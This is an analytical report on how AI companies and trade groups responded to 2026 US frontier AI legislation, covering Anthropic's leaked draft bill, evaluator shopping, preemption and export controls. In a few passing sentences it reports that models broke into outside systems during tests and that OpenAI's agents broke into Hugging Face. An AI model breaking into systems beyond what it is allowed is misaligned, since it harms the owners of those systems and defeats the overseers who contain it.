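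Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who had earlier found gaps in the Great American AI Act draft, objected to how Anthropic's draft treated evaluators. With no license or standard to meet, he wrote, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic had itself warned in June about this problem, which it called "evaluator shopping." The closest Cimino came to answering the objection was to say that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could help set standards for evaluators. Commerce would still have no power to set standards, and if the states did nothing, a developer could still hire a lenient evaluator.

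Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had praised OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. This imbalance is real but perhaps smaller in practice, because a judge would reach that question only after seeing Commerce's evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

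Calvin's objection to the draft as a whole is stronger. Because the petition process is demanding and the preemption clause blocks state action, he concluded that a court order restricting frontier models would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. If he is right, Congress would do better to pass nothing than this draft, at least for stopping a dangerous model.

Cimino defended the courts' role, saying that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the process to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. But he accepted that too strict a standard could keep the government from ever using the power, even when warranted. He did not say whether Anthropic would relax the draft's standard.

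Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the comparison. He argues that a chemical leak is an ordinary danger whose harm a court can weigh against the plant's benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act provides for something close to this. He takes seriously the danger that officials would abuse such a power, but thinks Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

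Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like." He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal law already displaces state law. He called the draft's wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it, partly to protect the states' role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic wanted to offer some preemption because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a bill that does not constrain regulation. Mowshowitz thought this response was better than defending the clause but replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong federal standard.

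They also disagreed about the harm thresholds. Cimino said Anthropic had taken them from California law and that they did not shield anyone from liability, but he conceded it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz regards the thresholds as an old compromise between industry and people worried about catastrophe, and thinks they are out of date because the attack on Hugging Face has given lawmakers a real case to examine. Nobody is known to have died or been seriously hurt in that attack, so a comparable incident would probably fall below the threshold. The same complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act.

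Hashim, who writes for the newsletter Transformer, also criticized the draft as too rigid for the pace of AI development. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and with state laws displaced, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI systems might be fully improving themselves within a year, and Hashim called it "indefensible" for a company with that forecast to propose such a law. Congress seems a poor choice as the only body able to update the rules, because it has not passed any frontier AI law since Altman's first testimony.

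Cimino defended the draft in general terms, saying that it put the June framework into legislative language and did not contain everything Anthropic eventually wanted. Some of the company's ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, were too new to turn into legal text. Mowshowitz replied that nobody expects a draft to contain a company's ideal law, but that Congress still learns from it what the company is asking for. He thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic was offering this draft as late as September.

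Hashim did think parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including its requirements for protecting AI companies against theft and intrusion and its ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Containment was already a practical concern, because models from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. The provisions Hashim preferred would add to Anthropic's own costs, which is some evidence that the company wanted more than protection for itself.

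### What the government had done to Anthropic's releases

Hashim and Mowshowitz explained the draft's caution about blocking powers in much the same way. Hashim attributed it to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

Early in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued in court that federal agencies were removing its Claude models and that business partners were rethinking their contracts. In March, federal judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction, Axios reported.

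Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the company did so late the same day.

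Export law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because it applied that law to the mere use of a model. The article also reported that developers and their customers were worried about what the government might do next.

Two weeks later Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter announced no change to the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Other developers therefore could not learn from the episode how to avoid similar controls.

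This history might well have led Anthropic to prefer judges to officials, especially after a judge sided with it in March. The company had listed court enforcement as an option in the framework two days before the shutdown order arrived, so the idea cannot have come from the shutdown. But the experience may have persuaded Anthropic to choose that option over the others.

Anthropic took a similar position in private that summer. In July it objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in the Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, according to Punchbowl News's sources, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. It also pushed for developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly. The sources said these disagreements put the senators' agreement on hold. If so, Anthropic helped delay the bill over a power it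 had seemed to support in general terms a month earlier, though it may have been objecting to how the senators had designed that power.

The draft might not have prevented another order like the one in June, which weakens the self-protection theory. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls, and export controls had taken Fable 5 offline. The clause barring other officials from suspending a model might not have helped either, since the June order formally restricted only foreigners' access. A company writing a law mainly to prevent another such order would have wanted to close that gap, though Anthropic may have thought no administration would agree to it.

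### Amodei's account in December

Amodei addressed the draft on December 7, in a long X post replying to an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He wrote that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legal form, and that he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company meant what it had proposed. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the post.

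He took responsibility for two mistakes. The team should not have made the language look complete, because readers would take it for a full bill if it leaked. The text was also too broad on federal preemption.

Amodei said he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill passed. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with lawmakers in Washington. By contrast, he said he had spent hours a day for several weeks on California's SB 1047, talked to other companies about their objections and personally written several alternative structures for the bill.

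His account makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for, since its federal affairs team gave the text to offices working on AI legislation. Amodei described it as not even a first draft or an opening position in negotiations, but a congressional aide who had asked Anthropic for bill language and received 37 pages would have had trouble knowing that.

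He also defended the court process, arguing that a blanket power to block models is less strict than it sounds. In his view, an agency with arbitrary power over releases may approve models too easily because it need not follow a disciplined procedure, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. He acknowledged that this looks like a defense of Anthropic's commercial interests and that the company has biases, but he asked critics not to dismiss the argument for that reason.

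Amodei's argument is plausible, since the June order against Fable 5 suggests how little an agency has to explain when no court is checking its work. But he compared a court process only with arbitrary power, and Congress has other choices. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give reasons and hold a hearing, and courts can review the final order, so officials would still have to justify themselves, though only after the model was offline. He also does not explain why the judge should owe no deference to the independent evaluator, whose finding of a significant risk could itself have been a ground for action under Anthropic's framework.

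Amodei said that the company had not changed its position, and that in June it had been the first large AI company to support a real power to block releases. On this point, Anthropic's June proposal went further than the bills then in Congress. The Great American AI Act draft provided only for court injunctions against violations. By late July the FRONTIER Act included emergency orders, but Anthropic's September draft still relied on a court and so went less far than the FRONTIER Act on blocking releases.

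He promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. He also backed waiting periods to slow down AI systems building better AI systems, and pacing rules that could block a model on safety grounds. He said federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed. Anthropic would support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched these ideas, he said, but he did not name a federal bill that did.

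## Comparing responses across companies and bills

Anthropic wrote a bill, and OpenAI endorsed part of one it did not write. Their largest competitors have said much less about the federal bills, although Google and Microsoft have described the kind of regulation they would accept.

### Google's plan and Microsoft's complaint

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI rules in June 2026, as Lawfare points out. Google (2026), in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. The plan has four parts:

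1. A company becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. At first this could mean a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Google wants a definition based on capabilities to replace that promptly.
2. Each member publishes a safety framework, and an independent auditor checks every year whether the company has followed it.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
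4. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could test the models against them.

It is hard to tell how close this comes to the license Altman proposed in 2023. An attestation records the developer's assurances but does not stop a release. Yet Google also wants the FARO to verify companies' safety practices before launch, and compares it to private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members." Such a body might eventually be able to delay a model's release, but Google doesn't say so explicitly.

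Google's chapter on frontier AI does not name the Great American AI Act draft, which came out the same month, but its conditions for audits would clash with the FRONTIER Act. Google wants auditors to work from predefined sets of documents, companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor finalizes a report, and final reports to go to the FARO in confidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO sees unredacted records, and the government gets the IVO's report at the same time as the developer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the yearly audits would end in a redacted public report, with copies for the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in. If Google still holds its June views, it would want changes to the bill's audit rules.

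Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Once the tests had proved effective, they could become mandatory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, and Musk and Altman called it thoughtful. The main objection, according to Kahn, is that brokerage firms fund FINRA, and critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accuse it of serving those firms over investors.

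That same month, Microsoft's Smith complained that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan without such rules (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). He said frontier models needed an assessment before release. He also thought the government had been right to act against Anthropic's Fable 5, and that it had used export controls because it had no other tool.

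This is Smith's third position. He endorsed licenses in 2023, warned against pre-approval in 2025, and in 2026 wanted the government to have better tools but not to be "heavy-handed." Two weeks after the interview, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed emergency orders and a hearing for the same situation he had described. Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it supports these measures.

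Both companies do take positions on some legislation. Google's head of federal affairs endorsed several bipartisan bills on job training in April 2026 (Wall, in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also supported a bill that month to collect data on AI's effect on jobs, according to a consultancy's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Those bills would place little burden on an AI developer, and endorsing them makes the developer look helpful.

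### Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia

The other four companies have left little evidence of what they think about the House bills. The chief executives of Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September, but signing a voluntary promise doesn't mean a company would support a law that enforces it.

Their other actions concern related subjects. xAI sued over a Colorado law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department moved to join the case in April, the same newsletter reports. A company could object to that law and still want AI models tested for biological weapons risks. On July 27, four days after the FRONTIER Act's introduction, Nvidia joined Microsoft, Hugging Face and others in an alliance to build open tools for AI security, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The alliance's pledge does not show what Nvidia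 thinks of the bill, though the timing is suggestive. The best available evidence of Amazon's position is indirect and comes from the trade associations it has belonged to.

These companies may also have thought the Senate negotiators' bill was less likely to affect them. It would have covered only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them, according to Stan. The FRONTIER Act has a fixed compute threshold, so it could cover more of the industry.

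### What the trade associations said

Trade associations speak for many companies at once, and they were quicker to comment. Four of them matter most here.

NetChoice, whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, called the Great American AI Act draft "a great start" on the day of its release. It praised the federal standard but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quoted only the objection, as evidence of industry pushback, making NetChoice seem more hostile than it was.

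The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) called the draft "credible and substantive." It liked the plans to strengthen CAISI and restore a system for sharing information about cyberattacks. It wanted to discuss the definitions, the thresholds, and the auditing and reporting duties, which cover most of what the draft would have required of frontier developers.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the draft as a step toward national rules that would avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation." When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse or criticize any provision.

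The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has campaigned mainly against state laws. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's position on the FRONTIER Act is unclear.

### The responses side by side

The table codes each company or association by what it said in public about the text of a bill or published draft:

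- **Endorsed:** it asked Congress to pass the whole bill.
- **Endorsed in part:** it supported some of the provisions without asking Congress to pass the whole bill.
- **Opposed:** it asked Congress to reject the bill. An objection to one provision is not enough.
- **No public statement found:** news coverage, the sponsors' materials and the company's own policy statements contain no comment on the bill.
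- **Unclear:** it said something relevant without revealing a position on the bill, or the evidence is too thin to treat its silence as established.

The entries for S. 2938 are based on Axios, FedScoop and Nextgov coverage of the bill's introduction, which included no comment from any developer. The last column gives the evidence for the other two texts.

| | S. 2938 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Evidence on the House texts |
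|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No public statement found | Endorsed in part | Endorsed in part | Lehane's July post; CBS News |
| Anthropic | No public statement found | Unclear | Unclear | Its June framework; Amodei's December post |
| Google | No public statement found | No public statement found | No public statement found | Google; Lori Trahan's office |
| Microsoft | No public statement found | No public statement found | No public statement found | Nolan; Lori Trahan's office |
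| Meta | No public statement found | Unclear | Unclear | Lori Trahan's office |
| xAI | No public statement found | Unclear | Unclear | Kahn, on Musk |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Lori Trahan's office |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Tech Policy Press |
| TechNet | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | TechNet on the draft; TechNet on the bill |
| NetChoice | Unclear | Endorsed in part | Unclear | NetChoice |
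| BSA | Unclear | Endorsed in part | Unclear | BSA |
| CCIA | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Broadband Breakfast |

The Senate draft has no column because the negotiators never published it, so every entry would be "unclear." Reporters' sources described OpenAI as the most supportive company and said Anthropic objected to one of the enforcement powers.

Lori Trahan's office appears often in the last column because it published a list of praise, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, five days after she introduced the bill. In it, people from nine organizations commend the bill, and none of the nine is a frontier developer or an industry trade association. Trahan would surely have included praise from Google or Microsoft if she had it, so the list is decent evidence that no developer had publicly endorsed the bill by July 28. It does not cover later statements, such as OpenAI's in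 September.

No company in the table endorsed a whole bill or asked Congress to reject one. Only four of the 36 entries record any support, all of it partial.

OpenAI and NetChoice also disagreed about independent assessors, though each endorsed some provisions. OpenAI singled out the FRONTIER Act's assessors for praise. NetChoice welcomed the federal standard in the earlier draft but complained most about the assessors.

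### Specificity against stringency

If detail makes companies withdraw support, they should react differently to an idea and a bill that are about equally strict. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and S. 2938 are the closest available pair. The license was stricter about release, since a model could fail its requirements, but S. 2938 is stricter in other ways, since developers of every size would have to hand over their weights on request.

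OpenAI and Microsoft both backed licensing in 2023, and neither appears to have commented on S. 2938. Their silence is roughly consistent with fading support, but both had already rejected pre-approval before the bill was written.

Hassabis's essay allows a comparison over a shorter period. Nadella endorsed it less than two weeks before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and Microsoft then seems to have said nothing about the bill. This is probably the best evidence in the 2026 record that executives prefer regulatory ideas to legislative text. It isn't conclusive, because the essay was also milder than the bill. The essay proposed an industry-funded regulator and tests that would be voluntary at first, while the FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary shut a model down.

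Comparing S. 2938 with the FRONTIER Act is a better test of the effect of stringency, since both bills were introduced and have sat in committee. The FRONTIER Act is at least as detailed, with three tiers of developers, licensed verifiers, and deadlines for nearly everything. Yet OpenAI endorsed part of it after saying nothing about S. 2938, and TechNet welcomed it warmly without taking a position. A company that disliked detail itself should have reacted worse to the more detailed bill.

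This comparison has limits, however. S. 2938 is stricter only before a release, and only the FRONTIER Act overrides state laws. OpenAI responded in September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the politics had changed, so it might have welcomed S. 2938 too if the senators had introduced it that month.

A bill that loosens rules got a much warmer reception. In September 2025, the month S. 2938 appeared, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* collected endorsements, including one from the chip designer Arm, which praised the "clarity and predictability" the bill would bring. The committee chose the quotations, and Arm does not compete with OpenAI, but the endorsement shows that technology companies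 will support an introduced bill when they like what it does.

Following one company over time removes the differences between companies, though not the differences between years. OpenAI is the only one with a clear enough record in all three periods:

| | May 2023 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI was responding to | Kennedy's request for reforms | Cruz's question about government approval | The FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement |
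| Specificity | An idea | An idea | Introduced bill text |
| Stringency | License, mandatory tests and audits | Prior approval | Audits every six months, with no approval before release |
| OpenAI's response | Proposed the license itself | "Disastrous" | Endorsed |

The proposal's specificity and strictness changed little between 2023 and 2025, so neither explains OpenAI's reversal. Between 2025 and 2026, the proposal became far more specific and less strict, and OpenAI supported it again. That renewed support fits a dislike of approval rules better than a dislike of detail, although OpenAI's very bad summer may also have contributed.

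### Do companies object to detail or to approval?

The complaints on record are often about too little detail. Nine days before it called the federal draft a great start, NetChoice (2026) testified against the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315. It argued that no established standards, certified auditors or method existed for auditing frontier models, although companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. It also objected that the bill didn't define terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". More specific text would have met much of that objection, as would dropping the audits, which NetChoice presumably preferred.

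Smith made a similar complaint in July 2026 about officials who restricted models without publishing their criteria, and detailed rules would have helped him.

Companies resist approval powers more consistently. OpenAI wants CAISI to test models without being able to block them, and Anthropic's draft would have left that decision to a judge. Google and Hassabis might accept mandatory checks before release, but from a body that the companies fund and help govern. All three developers would accept outsiders examining their models, but they disagree about who, if anyone, could then block a release. Only Anthropic has publicly offered that power to a government agency acting alone, and only as one of several options it published in June.

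Confidentiality is another point of disagreement, largely separate from approval. Google wants audit reports kept from the public, and NetChoice worries about trade secrets. OpenAI asked for independent assessment and did not make confidentiality a condition of its support for the IVOs. A senator seeking Google's support might therefore have more success limiting what auditors publish than weakening the audits.

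### Is preemption the price of support?

NetChoice objected more strongly to an audit requirement in Illinois than to one in a federal draft. On May 26, it called the Illinois mandate an "impossible compliance burden." On June 4, it welcomed the federal draft, which would have required outside audits every six months and overridden the Illinois law. It complained about the federal audits only in passing.

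But preemption may not be the whole explanation. CAISI would have licensed the federal auditors, which partly addresses NetChoice's complaint that nobody was certified to do the work. The Illinois bill was also close to passing, while the federal text was a discussion draft whose sponsors had invited comments. An association has more to gain from a friendly response at that earlier stage.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption of state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on his assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that no independent estimate supports the figure. Still, the estimate shows how important preemption is to CCIA, and it helps explain why an association might tolerate audits to get a single federal rule.

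Other responses fit the idea less well. BSA praised the federal draft without mentioning state laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits, which came with no federal preemption. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to override the states without a rigorous federal law, although its September draft did not meet that standard. Google has supported some state initiatives and asks only that the federal government lead on national security.

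Advocacy groups have treated preemption as a drawback. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far, then backed the FRONTIER Act once the sponsors had narrowed the clause, according to a statement in Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had thought the June draft harmful overall, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." The sponsors did not visibly lose any industry support by narrowing the clause. TechNet was as polite as before, and OpenAI endorsed the IVOs afterward. However, the July bill would still have displaced the state frontier laws, which developers probably most want to replace.

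Trahan's November revision drops preemption, which would have benefited the companies, but keeps the audits. According to her November 19 summary, the new FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor and let states keep laws that protect people more. If OpenAI still supports the IVOs once the full text is out, its support did not depend on preemption. If it stops voicing support, the companies' critics will have a good argument that its support did depend on preemption.

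### Foreign and open-weight developers

Whether a company fears being overtaken or just wants to burden its competitors, it has reason to demand that a rule cover foreign developers. The responses to the House bills contain surprisingly few such demands. In their statements, NetChoice, BSA and TechNet do not ask whether the rules would bind Chinese companies or developers that release their weights. They may have seen no need to ask, because both S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act cover foreign developers in American commerce. But a foreign developer with low revenue could still avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits, which seems a large enough gap for the associations to mention. In July 2026, just before the bill's introduction, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that Kahn described as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

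Hassabis's proposal covers foreign developers most directly. If his tests became mandatory, any company that wanted American users would have to submit its model. Kahn points out that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military and never offer it in the United States.

Google pursues the same goal slightly differently. It wants other governments to recognize the FARO's verification automatically, so that a model cleared in the United States would not need checking again elsewhere. That would spread American standards without an international authority like the one Altman had described, and would spare Google from having to satisfy several regulators.

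The companies differ on open-weight models. OpenAI's September proposal would exempt them. Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the standards body's board but does not appear to exempt its models. Google's definition of a member depends on whether a company has developed a frontier model, regardless of how it releases the model. OpenAI's exemption is odd if the company wants a universal rule, because a developer could avoid the duties by releasing its model's weights. The exemption makes more sense as a way to avoid a fight with open-source developers, who in 2023 had accused Altman of trying to shut them out.

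### What public statements leave out

Three texts are too few to separate the possible causes. Specificity, stringency, preemption and the political climate all changed between S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and no two bills differ in only one of them. Some bills drew too little comment to help. For example, Tech Policy Press reported that two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. A company's response to that bill would show whether it accepts a technical duty that involves no auditor, license or regulator's approval.

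A company's silence on a bill is also hard to interpret. Google may have said nothing about the FRONTIER Act because it dislikes the audits, is waiting for the final text, or has decided to let its associations speak for it. Associations are an imperfect guide to any one member's position because they tend to say what the whole membership can tolerate, which favors vague praise and complaints about cost.

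The most informative lobbying happens in private. The public learned about Anthropic's objections in the Senate talks from anonymous sources, and about its draft bill from a leak. Other companies may have sent Congress similar drafts that nobody leaked. If so, Anthropic looks worse than its competitors partly because outsiders know more about it.

Federal lobbying disclosures provide a little of this information. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists and the outside firms they hire file quarterly reports. Each report gives the amount spent (rounded to the nearest $10,000), the subjects and often the bill numbers, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted.

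A quarterly federal lobbying report does not have to give the company's position on a bill. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has said nothing publicly about H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, but reports spending $1.2 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and lists the bill among 25 others it lobbied on. Readers would learn that the company was not indifferent to the bill. They could not tell whether it wanted to pass the bill, defeat it or remove the emergency orders, whether it had spent $10,000 or $1 million on the bill, or which members of Congress its lobbyists had met.

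Lobbying reports are least informative about early-stage legislation. The Senate negotiators' bill had no number, so a company lobbying on it could describe the subject as broadly as "issues related to artificial intelligence." Companies also don't have to attach the text they give to congressional offices, so Anthropic could have filed an accurate report on its 37 pages that mentioned only AI legislation.

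The law also misses some of the most influential people, because it requires a company to name employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying for it over a quarter. A chief executive who meets a few senators in a week would rarely be listed. Trade associations file separately, which makes it difficult to trace what any one member wanted. The reports also arrive late. Those covering the last quarter of 2026, when Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, are due on January 20, 2027, more than two weeks after this Congress ends and its bills expire.
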